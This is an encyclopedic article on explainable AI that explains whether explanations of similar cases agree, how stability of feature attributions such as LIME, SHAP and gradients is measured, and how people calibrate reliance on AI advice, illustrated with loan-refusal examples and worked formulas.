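# Consistent explanations and calibrated reliance: whether AI systems explain similar cases alike, and how people decide when to follow them

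## What are consistent explanations and calibrated reliance?

Explainable AI is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain the outputs of systems too complicated to inspect directly. Researchers call explanations consistent when they agree with one another, for instance when two nearly identical cases get nearly identical reasons. People's reliance on a system is calibrated, or appropriate, when they follow its correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones.

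Suppose Nadia and Tom are both 32, each earn $50,000 a year and ask the same bank for the same loan. Nadia has $4,000 in her current account and Tom has $4,010, but their files otherwise match. The bank's model refuses them both. Nadia's letter gives a low account balance as the main reason, while Tom's gives the length of the loan and doesn't mention his balance. The $10 difference can hardly account for the different reasons. Nadia and Tom have no way to tell whether the model weighed their files differently, the software that produces the reasons is erratic, or neither letter has much to do with how the model works.

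A US lender that turns someone down must state its "principal reasons". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the rules as requiring reasons that reflect what the model's decision was based on. In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives a refused applicant the right to a clear and meaningful explanation under certain circumstances, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

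### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input, or "feature", for its influence on the output. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes it as a function that takes in a case with *n* features and returns *n* scores. LIME, a widely used tool, runs the model on variations of the case, fits a simple linear model to the outputs and reports that linear model's weights. SHAP, also widely used, removes features in many combinations, replaces them with values from other people's records, and averages how much the output changes when a given feature is restored. Gradient methods use the model's internals to measure how steeply the output changes with each input value. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) includes a typical example of an attribution, in a scenario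 where an applicant with an income of $3,069 a month is denied a loan of $71,000 over 480 months. The explanation ranks credit history first, then loan amount, then income, with gender in eleventh place. The ranking shows how much each feature mattered but not whether it helped or hurt the applicant, whose credit history was good.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The same applicant learns that a loan term of 408 months or less, with everything else the same, would have brought approval. Loan term was only ninth in the ranking. The two explanations do not contradict each other, since one shows how much each factor weighed and the other shows a change that would have led to approval. But an applicant who saw only one of them would have a different idea of what to do next depending on which one it was.

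A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. A loan officer might paste Tom's file into a chatbot, ask for a recommendation and read that the bank should refuse because his income leaves little room for repayments. Such text usually argues that the answer is right but may not report how the model reached it, a distinction that Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) draw in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that the model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to a record of that process, and that asking for an explanation may alter the answer. They recommend treating self-explanations as arguments to weigh. That seems right for the loan officer, who can judge whether Tom's income covers the repayments without knowing how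 the model reached its answer. Self-explanations can still provide evidence about the model, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help predict a model's behaviour.

### Kinds of consistency

Nadia and Tom ran into a failure of stability, which is consistency across similar inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, require that a slight change to the input that barely affects the prediction should barely affect the explanation too. They apply this only to very similar inputs, because nobody should expect a student and a pensioner to get the same reasons. Even similar cases may have different explanations for good reason. Dix, Turchi and colleagues, in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, imagine a man who likes a blue Fiat 500 because it is small and later likes a blue Mini because it is blue. His reasons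 are coherent, though they may not sound it, because he was comparing the Fiat with an SUV and the blue Mini with a striped Mini.

An explanation method is repeatable if it gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an applicant rejected by a credit model. SHAP first ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top factors. When it is run again on the same file and model, it ranks three different factors highest, namely savings, checking account and credit history. The results vary because the software uses a random sample of feature combinations. An exact calculation would take too much computation, since 16 features would require 32,768 combinations for each feature.

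Method agreement is consistency across explanation tools. If the bank ran both LIME and SHAP on Nadia's file, the two might rank different factors first. The problem predates both tools. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) recounts that US credit regulations give lenders more than one way to select the principal reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with people who only just passed, or compared with all applicants. Two lenders with identical scoring systems could therefore give the same applicant different reasons while both following the rules.

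Explanations can also change across versions of a model. If the bank retrains its model and Nadia applies again with the same file, the bank may refuse her again but give a different reason. Dix and colleagues compare this with a nutritionist who has always recommended a varied diet for its vitamins but, after reading recent studies, now recommends the same diet for its effect on gut bacteria. Such a change may well be justified.

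A single response is internally consistent if all its statements can be true together. In sessions that Kim and colleagues observed, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, then added in the same response that each had hosted twice.

Internal consistency is the only one of these kinds that Nadia can check from her letter alone. She would discover the instability only if she met Tom. If she applied again, she might notice a change between versions, but she could not tell whether the model had been retrained or a rerun of the same model had happened to come out differently. She cannot check method agreement at all, because running a second tool requires access to the model. A loan officer who reads forty letters a week is more likely to notice instability, and a chatbot user is better placed still, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice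 or rephrase it. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study noticed that ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, and kept asking until the matter was settled.

Researchers use conflicting terms for the consistency of explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses "continuity" for agreement between explanations of similar inputs and reserves "consistency" for identical inputs. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) uses "consistency" for agreement under small variations in the input, and gives "stability" and "robustness" as synonyms. Conti and colleagues measure "stability" across reruns. A claim that a method is stable therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers varied and what they held fixed.

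### Consistency, faithfulness and plausibility

None of these kinds of agreement establishes faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two. They worried that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, would mistake the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case.

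An explanation can have any one of the three properties without the other two. Suppose a faulty tool puts the application's reference number at the top of every list. Its output is perfectly consistent, but the model never reads the reference number and no applicant would believe the explanation. A text generator trained on explanations people wrote could instead produce a new, sensible-sounding reason each time. Its explanations would be plausible, but they may vary from one applicant to the next, and they aren't derived from the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose fluent and persuasive explanations can miss the computations that influenced the output. Finally, suppose the model has picked up a quirk from its training data and gives weight to the hour an application arrived, but only for balances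 under $4,005. An accurate explanation would look absurd, and it would cite the hour to Nadia but not to Tom, even though their cases are nearly identical.

That last case affects what one can infer from the two letters. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much research relies on what they call the prediction assumption, which holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, at least one of the letters is unfaithful. But the assumption may fail. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt it for language models in particular, because removing a comma can change the output, so two inputs that a person would call the same are not alike for the model. Even if the letters matched, that would not show that either is faithful.

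Faithfulness is hard to test directly, and the available tests can disagree. One test keeps only the features an explanation cites and checks whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency). Another deletes those features and checks whether the prediction changes (comprehensiveness). Suppose a model refuses anyone with a low balance or a past default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only the balance gets the best possible sufficiency score, because a low balance alone brings a refusal. It gets a zero for comprehensiveness, because the default still brings a refusal when the balance is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" leaves choices open, which people have to settle and defend for each use of an explanation.

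### Trust and reliance

On the human side, the confusion is between trust and reliance. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe how the two can differ. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice, and they may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. For example, a loan officer may have to rely on such a system to meet a daily quota.

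Nor is more reliance always better. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, arrange the possibilities in a grid of four cells. Applied to a loan officer who takes advice from a model, it looks like this:

| | The officer follows the system | The officer does not follow it |
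|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Appropriate reliance: she refuses a borrower who would have defaulted | Under-reliance: she lends to that borrower against the advice |
| **The system is wrong** | Over-reliance: she refuses a borrower who would have repaid | Appropriate self-reliance: she lends to that borrower against the advice |

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice (the top-left and bottom-right cells). An officer who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will make few mistakes, but she will repeat every error the system makes. Raees and Papangelis would call that compliance, because she never tells good advice from bad.

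The grid works only if an output is either right or wrong and somebody eventually finds out which. A chatbot's half-correct essay meets neither condition. The grid also grades people by results, which can be unfair. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time, and unsure of the answer, defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time, but the system is wrong in this case. The grid counts this as over-reliance, though most people would say she chose well. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by how the case turned out, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether she had good reason to expect the system to do better than she would. Most experiments measure outcome-graded reliance.

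### From consistent reasons to calibrated reliance

The hope is that consistent explanations let people predict an AI system, and that people who can predict it will know when to follow it. This expectation comes from ordinary life. Dix and colleagues take up Myers and Chater's argument that a human explanation commits the person who gives it, so someone who says he prefers sausages to poultry should choose the sausages next time. In more technical terms, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that if an explanation stays roughly constant around a case, people can use it there as an approximate stand-in for the model.

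Applicants appear to reason along these lines too. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who is advised by the bank to raise her balance to $14,000. She may well assume that people of similar age, income and savings would get the same advice, that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. All of this could be true if the model is simple, but any of it could be false if the model is complicated, and the explanation would read the same in both cases.

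The hope is that a loan officer who reads many letters citing account balance will learn what the model relies on and be able to guess its decision on the next file. If she then meets an applicant who she knows emptied his account last week to pay the deposit on a house, she would overrule the refusal, because she has information about the balance that the model lacks. She would keep following the model in other cases.

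Each step can fail. If the letters are stable but unfaithful, she has learned a rule that the model does not use. If they are faithful, she can predict the model's verdict, but she still needs her own knowledge of borrowers to know whether it is correct. People might also learn when to follow a system whose explanations are false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing true about how the model works. Better decisions in an experiment therefore don't prove that the explanations were faithful.

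## How is the stability of an explanation measured?

To measure stability, researchers pick a case and some similar ones, explain them all with the same tool and compare the explanations. A bank could take Nadia's file, make fifty copies with slightly different balances, run SHAP on all of them and count how often the top reason changes. Each step involves a choice, so two researchers can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

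### Choosing the neighbours

The usual way to get neighbours is to add a little random noise to the input. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) took 100 test cases from each of three datasets, including one of German bank clients, and generated 50 noisy copies of each case. Noise suits pixels and account balances but not categories or counts, because it can produce impossible values such as 1.03 existing loans. For the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, which consist of categories, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead looked for neighbours among about 600 real test cases. Using real cases avoids impossible values, but a given case may have few close neighbours or none.

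For text, researchers can paraphrase the input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced words in film reviews with dictionary synonyms, with a 20% chance of replacement. A synonym can change the meaning of a review, as when a "cheap" film becomes an "inexpensive" one, and a change in the explanation might then be correct.

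Researchers also have to decide whether the prediction must stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues keep only neighbours with the same predicted class, which makes sense because a refusal and an approval should have different reasons. But this is a weak safeguard, since the model may be barely convinced of one refusal and almost certain of the other. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also limit the gap between the model's scores. They count an input *x̃* as similar to *x* only if

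$$\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 \le \rho \quad \text{and} \quad |F_y(\tilde{x})-F_y(x)| \le \delta$$

where *F<sub>y</sub>* is the model's raw score for the class it predicted for *x*. Plain noise does badly by this standard. When they changed pixels at random by up to 0.05, the model misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. They instead trained a generator on about 1,500 copies of a single image to produce variants that the model scores alike. With these neighbours, explanation methods came out in the same order of stability whether the model was well trained or badly trained, while an older measure gave different orders. Their limit is loose, though. They let the raw score differ by as much as 5, which on its own can cut the odds of the predicted class by a factor of about 150.

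Stability tests need this care because the model itself can be unstable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) separates the model's sensitivity from the explanation's. A faithful explanation would have to reflect the bank model's quirk about balances under $4,005, and a stability test that leaves out the model's behaviour would count the resulting change as a fault in the explanation tool.

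### The local Lipschitz estimate

The best-known measure comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and takes the worst result among the neighbours:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the list of attribution scores for input *x*, the double bars denote straight-line distance, and *B<sub>ε</sub>*(*x*) is the set of inputs within distance *ε* of *x*. A high value means a small change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation.

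Suppose a model takes two inputs, an applicant's bank balance and her monthly income, both in units of $10,000. One applicant has the inputs (0.50, 0.30) and another has (0.51, 0.30), so only their balances differ, by $100. The tool gives the first applicant the attributions (0.40, −0.10) and the second (0.10, 0.20). The explanations differ by (0.30, −0.30), a distance of √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42. The inputs are 0.01 apart, so the ratio of the distance between explanations to the distance between inputs is about 42.

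Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe this quantity as unitless, but it depends on the units of the input. If the bank records the same two files in thousands of dollars, the inputs are 0.1 apart and the ratio falls to 4.2. In single dollars, they are 100 apart and the ratio is 0.0042, even though the applicants, the model and the explanations are the same. This example assumes a tool like SHAP, whose scores are in units of the model's output; gradients would change along with the input units. Units also affect which cases count as neighbours, and if one input is in dollars and another in years, the dollars will account for most of the distance. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting every input on a common scale, such as standard deviations, but readers then need to know which scale they used.

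Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of the ratio is ideal in general, and they use it only to compare methods. These comparisons take some care because, as Subhash and colleagues note, methods report scores of different sizes. A tool whose scores are ten times as large will get a ratio ten times as high for the same pattern of change.

The worst neighbour is also hard to find. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed their search 200 evaluations for each case, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Such a search may miss the true maximum, and with fewer evaluations it is more likely to make a method look more stable than it is. Ruling out a worse neighbour takes a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate.

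For some methods the ratio has no maximum at all. Many neural networks behave like a surface made of flat pieces, and the gradient jumps where two pieces meet. Two inputs on either side of the join can be as close together as one likes, so the ratio can be as large as one likes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, drop the division for this reason and report only the largest change in the explanation within a radius *r*:

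$$\text{max-sensitivity}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r} \|e(x')-e(x)\|$$

For the two applicants, this gives 0.42. A single unusual neighbour can still determine the result. Subhash and colleagues describe an alternative by Bhatt, Weller and Moura that averages over the neighbours. The average seems better for measuring how erratic a bank's letters are in general, while the maximum is closer to what matters for the applicant who gets the strange letter.

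Randomness in the tool can also inflate the ratio. If two SHAP runs on the same file typically give scores 0.05 apart, comparing that file with a neighbour 0.01 away will give a ratio of about 5, even if the tool treats the two files alike. At a distance of 0.001, the ratio will be about 50. Tests of SHAP or LIME that use this ratio should first check how much the explanation varies when the input stays the same. Otherwise they will confuse repeatability with stability.

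### Measures relative to the model's behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues had two complaints about the 2018 measure. It takes no account of what happens inside the model, and it assumes that the model behaves in the same way on inputs that look alike. They propose three replacements. All three start from the percentage change in each attribution score, which they combine into one number:

$$C_e = \left\|\frac{e(x')-e(x)}{e(x)}\right\|_p$$

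They differ in what they divide it by:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{C_e}{\max(C_x,\ \epsilon_{min})}$$

$$\text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{C_e}{\max(C_r,\ \epsilon_{min})}$$

$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{C_e}{\max(\|h(x')-h(x)\|_p,\ \epsilon_{min})}$$

Relative input stability (RIS) divides by *C<sub>x</sub>*, the percentage change in the input. Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by *C<sub>r</sub>*, the percentage change in the activity of the network's inner layers. Relative output stability (ROS) divides by the change in *h*(*x*), the raw scores that the model turns into a class. The small constant *ε<sub>min</sub>* prevents division by zero, and the subscript *p* stands for the type of distance, which can vary. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower values are better.

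For the two applicants, the first attribution changes by 75% and the second by 300%, which combine to about 3.09. The balance changes by 2%, so the relative input stability is 3.09 / 0.02, or about 155. This number is the same whether the balance is measured in dollars or thousands of dollars. If the model's raw score differs by 0.05 between the two files, the relative output stability is about 62. If the raw score differed by 1, it would be about 3, because a larger difference in the model's output justifies a larger change in the explanation.

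Using percentages also causes problems. Most of the 3.09 comes from income, the less important factor in the first explanation, because a small score can easily change by several hundred per cent. If the first explanation had given income a score of zero, the formula would divide by zero, since the safeguard covers only the lower half of the fraction. The order of the applicants also matters, since starting from the second instead of the first raises the relative input stability from 155 to 171.

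Agarwal and colleagues tested seven methods and found that the median input score was always lower than the median representation and output scores, so scores on different measures can't be compared directly. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures. The representation measure requires access to the network's inner layers, so a bank that buys its model from a vendor can't use it.

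None of these measures has replaced the others. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which proposes a new gradient method, reports max-sensitivity, the local Lipschitz constant and relative input stability.

### Simpler comparisons

Many researchers skip the division and just compare two explanations directly. The two applicants' explanations score as follows:

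| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The direction of the two lists of scores (1 is the same, 0 is unrelated, −1 is opposite) | 0.22 |
| Top-*k* overlap | The share of the *k* highest-ranked features that appear in both lists | 0% for *k* = 1, 100% for *k* = 2 |
| Rank correlation | The order of the features (1 is the same, −1 is reversed) | −1 |
| Flip rate | The share of pairs in which the top feature changes | One flip in one pair |

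The cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching scores, 0.40 × 0.10 + (−0.10) × 0.20 = 0.02, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, 0.412 × 0.224. It compares only direction, so it would be 1 if one explanation had the same pattern as the other at a tenth of the size.

Top-*k* overlap depends heavily on *k*. With two features and *k* = 2, for example, it is always 100%. Rank-based measures can also exaggerate tiny differences. If two features score 0.201 and 0.200 for one applicant and 0.200 and 0.201 for the next, the top feature changes even though the explanations are nearly identical. When there are many features, a rank correlation may depend mostly on the order of those that hardly matter.

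The overlap of the top few features is probably the most relevant measure for a letter that gives an applicant the main reasons for a refusal, because the applicant never sees the other features. An engineer who wants to know how far the model's score would move needs the sizes of the attributions, which neither rank nor cosine similarity preserves.

### Proposals from 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index. They make a small change, measure how far the explanation moves on average (the "drift", *Δ*), and convert this to a score between 0 and 1:

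$$\text{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)}$$

One version of the index adds noise to the input. Others add redundant features, compare successive versions of the model, shift the data, or follow a sequence through time. The index covers more kinds of change than the older measures, but it has the same problem of scale. With ordinary distance as the measure of drift, the two applicants' explanations give 1 / 1.42, or about 0.70. A tool that reported the same scores at a tenth of the size would get 0.96.

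Sengupta and colleagues tested the index on brain recordings, movement-sensor data and Norwegian electricity demand. One method they tested, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. With noisy inputs, its drift was close to 1 on all three datasets, giving an index of about 0.5. SHAP's drift ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. They conclude that common methods are often unreliable, especially when features are redundant.

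However, their main results table is a poor basis for ranking methods. It lists a drift of −0.29 between model versions for SHAP on the sensor data, though drift is a distance and cannot be negative. One method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction, and the rows for two statistical baselines contain dependence scores instead of drift. On the brain recordings, random explanations drifted less over time (0.004) than those from SHAP (0.012) or Integrated Gradients (0.024), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low drift indicates reliability.

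Sakib and colleagues measure stability with the Explanation Stability Score (ESS), the average cosine similarity between SHAP explanations for pairs of inputs with the same label. They tested it on three older language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. On test reviews from one dataset, BERT scored 0.110, RoBERTa 0.200 and DistilBERT 0.006. Replacing words with synonyms lowered BERT's score to 0.095, a statistically significant drop (*p* = 0.021).

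These low scores do not show that the explanations are unstable, because they measure how uniform a model's explanations are within a class. Two positive reviews may have nothing in common except that the reviewers liked the film, and if one praises the acting and the other the music, their explanations should differ. The synonym test compares how similar the original reviews' explanations are to one another with how similar the paraphrased reviews' explanations are to one another. It does not compare a review's explanation with that of its own paraphrase, so every explanation could change completely and the score could stay the same.

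Conti and colleagues measure repeatability, since they explain the same input 50 times. Each feature then has a spread of scores, and they check whether the spreads of different features overlap. Their measure of "attribution separability" is

$$d(p,q) = 1-\frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

where *p* and *q* are the distributions of two features' scores. It is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all. An explanation is *k*-stable if its top *k* features are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.9. For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, this means that the two averages must be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If Alice's credit amount scores 0.30 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the next factor has to average below about 0.17 before the bank can be confident of their order.

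On four tabular datasets with a random forest model, SHAP's *k* was at least as high as LIME's in every case for two datasets, and in 96% and 74% of cases for the other two. Part of this advantage came from the settings, because SHAP's sample on the first two datasets was so large that its scores barely varied between runs.

Conti and colleagues warn that a low *k* does not make an explanation unfaithful. If two factors affect the model's output equally, their scores should overlap. The top factors may also be reliable as a set even when their order is not. On data about customers who leave a company, LIME's top six factors were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, while its top four were in only about 30%. A bank with similar results could list six reasons without ranking them.

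### Constant explanations

Suppose a tool gives every applicant the same explanation, with 0.40 for balance and −0.10 for income. Its Lipschitz ratio is 0, its cosine similarity is 1, and its top feature never changes. Its reliability index and ESS are both perfect, and because the explanation is the same on every run, it passes the separability test. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation, however meaningless, gets the best possible score on any measure of this kind.

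Sengupta and colleagues compared a constant explainer with one that multiplies each gradient by the input value, and checked how well a simple model could predict the outcome from the features each explainer ranked highest. The constant explainer had a perfect index over time, 1.00, but its features had almost no predictive value (an R² of about 0, where 1 is perfect). The gradient explainer had an index of only 0.21 but an R² of 0.87, so it was much better at finding predictive features despite being less stable. This doesn't test faithfulness, because a feature can predict the outcome even if the model being explained didn't use it.

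A constant explanation can also be true. In a linear model each input has the same weight for everyone, so the gradient is the same for every applicant and describes the model exactly. The stability score is perfect in both cases, and telling them apart requires a comparison with the model. Yeh and colleagues do this with a measure they call infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity}(x) = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}e(x) - \big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

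The formula measures how well the explanation predicts the change in the model's output *f* when the input changes by an amount *I*, averaging the squared error over many such changes. If the tool gives balance a weight of 0.40, lowering the balance by 0.1 should lower the output by 0.04. If the output falls by 0.04 for one applicant but by 0.30 for another, the constant explanation is right about the first and badly wrong about the second.

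Stability and faithfulness can improve together, but a stable method can also rank low on faithfulness. On images of handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Kiourti and colleagues, who measured faithfulness with a correlation instead of a squared error, ranked SmoothGrad second for stability and last for faithfulness among the methods they compared. A bank that chose SmoothGrad for its stability would still have to test how faithful the method is on the bank's own model.

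## How stable are feature attributions, and why do they change?

Popular attribution tools often give quite different scores for nearly identical inputs, and the right response depends on the cause. If the difference between Nadia's letter and Tom's comes from random numbers in the software, the bank can run the tool for longer and the letters will converge. If the model itself responds differently to the two files, both letters may be right, and running the tool for longer won't make them match.

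### How LIME, SHAP and gradients produce scores

LIME's variations of a case are random, for example copies of Nadia's file with different balances, incomes and loan terms. When LIME fits its linear model to the outputs, it gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. Fitting means choosing the numbers *w*<sub>0</sub>, *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on that minimise

$$\sum_{k} \pi(z_k)\Big(f(z_k)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2$$

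Here *z<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*-th copy, *f*(*z<sub>k</sub>*) is the model's output for it and *π*(*z<sub>k</sub>*) is its weight. The numbers *w<sub>i</sub>* are the attribution scores. Each run draws new copies, so the scores can differ between runs. They also depend on settings such as how far the copies spread and how quickly the weight falls with distance.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose the software starts with a file full of stand-in values and restores Nadia's real entries one at a time. Each entry gets credit for the change in the model's output at the moment it goes in. That credit depends on the order, since a high income may matter less once the model already has a high balance, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature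 Attributions*, write it as

$$\phi_i(f,x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\big)$$

where *d* is the number of features, *S* is a set of features already in place, and *f*(*x<sub>S</sub>*) is the output when only those features have their real values. As in Alice's case, the software usually estimates the average from a random sample.

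Lin and colleagues describe three common ways to choose the stand-in values. The first is to use a single fixed file, called a baseline, which might be all zeros. The second is to average over values from other people's records. The third is to average only over values that are realistic given the entries already in place, so the stand-in for Nadia's income would suit a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account.

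Plain gradients involve no sampling. The software calculates each slope by working backwards through the network's layers, and it gets the same answer every time. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the value of the input. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline *x̄* to the real input, then multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x}+t(x-\bar{x})\big)\,dt$$

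Integrated Gradients is deterministic but, like SHAP, depends on a baseline. SmoothGrad's attributions can vary between runs because it adds random noise to the input.

### Random sampling

Sampling is most likely to change which of two features ranks higher when their scores are nearly equal. Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, *f* = max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>). At the point (0.51, 0.50) the output is 0.51, and with stand-in values of zero it is 0. If *x*<sub>1</sub> goes in first, the output rises from 0 to 0.51 and *x*<sub>2</sub> then adds nothing. If *x*<sub>2</sub> goes in first, the output rises to 0.50 and *x*<sub>1</sub> then adds 0.01. The exact Shapley values are therefore (0.51 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.26 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and (0 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.25 for *x*<sub>2</sub>.

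A tool wouldn't need to sample when there are only two orders, but if one drew ten orders at random, *x*<sub>2</sub> would come out ahead in 38% of runs. That share would still be about 38% with a hundred draws, and reducing it to 2% would take around 10,000. Far fewer draws would be needed if one feature had a clear lead. Alice's top three factors all changed when SHAP ran again on her file, possibly because many of her factors had similar scores.

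Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's early and influential test of LIME and SHAP did not allow for this kind of noise. They trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on several standard datasets, then searched for the highest Lipschitz ratio near each case in a random sample of test cases. For one case in a dataset of Boston house prices, the worst ratio was 18.17 for LIME and 6.98 for SHAP. The order was reversed on the COMPAS records, where they used a simpler model and the worst pair scored 3.63 for SHAP and 0.67 for LIME.

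They concluded that most current methods were not robust to small changes in the input. That may well be right, but they report no comparison of two LIME runs on the same input, so we can't tell how much of the 18.17 was noise. A random forest's output also moves in steps, so a tiny change in one input can push a case over a threshold and change the output. The search did not rule out such neighbours. For these datasets, the ratios therefore reflect both the model's behaviour and LIME's randomness.

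One of their comparisons can't show whether the neural network or the tools' sampling made explanations unstable. On artificial data with two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier and erratic explanations of a small neural network. But sampling noise nearly vanishes on a linear model. When a model's output is a straight-line function of its inputs, LIME fits the same line to any sample of points, and in SHAP a feature adds the same amount to the output whatever order the features are added in. The linear classifier's explanations would therefore have been stable even if sampling caused the erratic explanations of the network.

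Their test on a photograph of a bull mastiff is more informative because it used plain gradients. The network gave the original picture and a nearly indistinguishable copy the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the heat maps of important pixels looked very different. Computing those maps involves no randomness, so the difference came from the network.

### Sharp bends in the model's function

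The max function shows how this can happen. The points (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are 0.014 apart, and the function outputs 0.51 for both. The table gives each method's scores for *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> and the Lipschitz ratio.

| Method | Scores at (0.51, 0.50) | Scores at (0.50, 0.51) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.51 and 0 | 0 and 0.51 | 51 |
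| LIME with widely spread copies | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 | about 6 |
| Exact SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | 0.26 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 1 |
| Exact SHAP, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 | 1 |

(The LIME row assumes copies with a standard deviation of 0.1, all weighted equally, and enough of them to remove the sampling noise.)

The gradient is as unstable as it could be here, yet it is exactly right at both points. At (0.51, 0.50), a tiny increase in *x*<sub>1</sub> raises the output by the same amount, and a tiny increase in *x*<sub>2</sub> does nothing. At (0.50, 0.51), the roles are reversed. A tool that gave the same slopes at both points would be wrong about at least one. An explanation can therefore be both faithful and unstable. Integrated Gradients has the same instability, because the path from zero to either point stays on one side of the bend.

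Exact SHAP scores change only in proportion to the input, because SHAP is built from the model's outputs, which change gradually here, and not from its slopes, which jump. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the stand-ins are a fixed baseline or other people's values, then

$$\|\phi(f,x)-\phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

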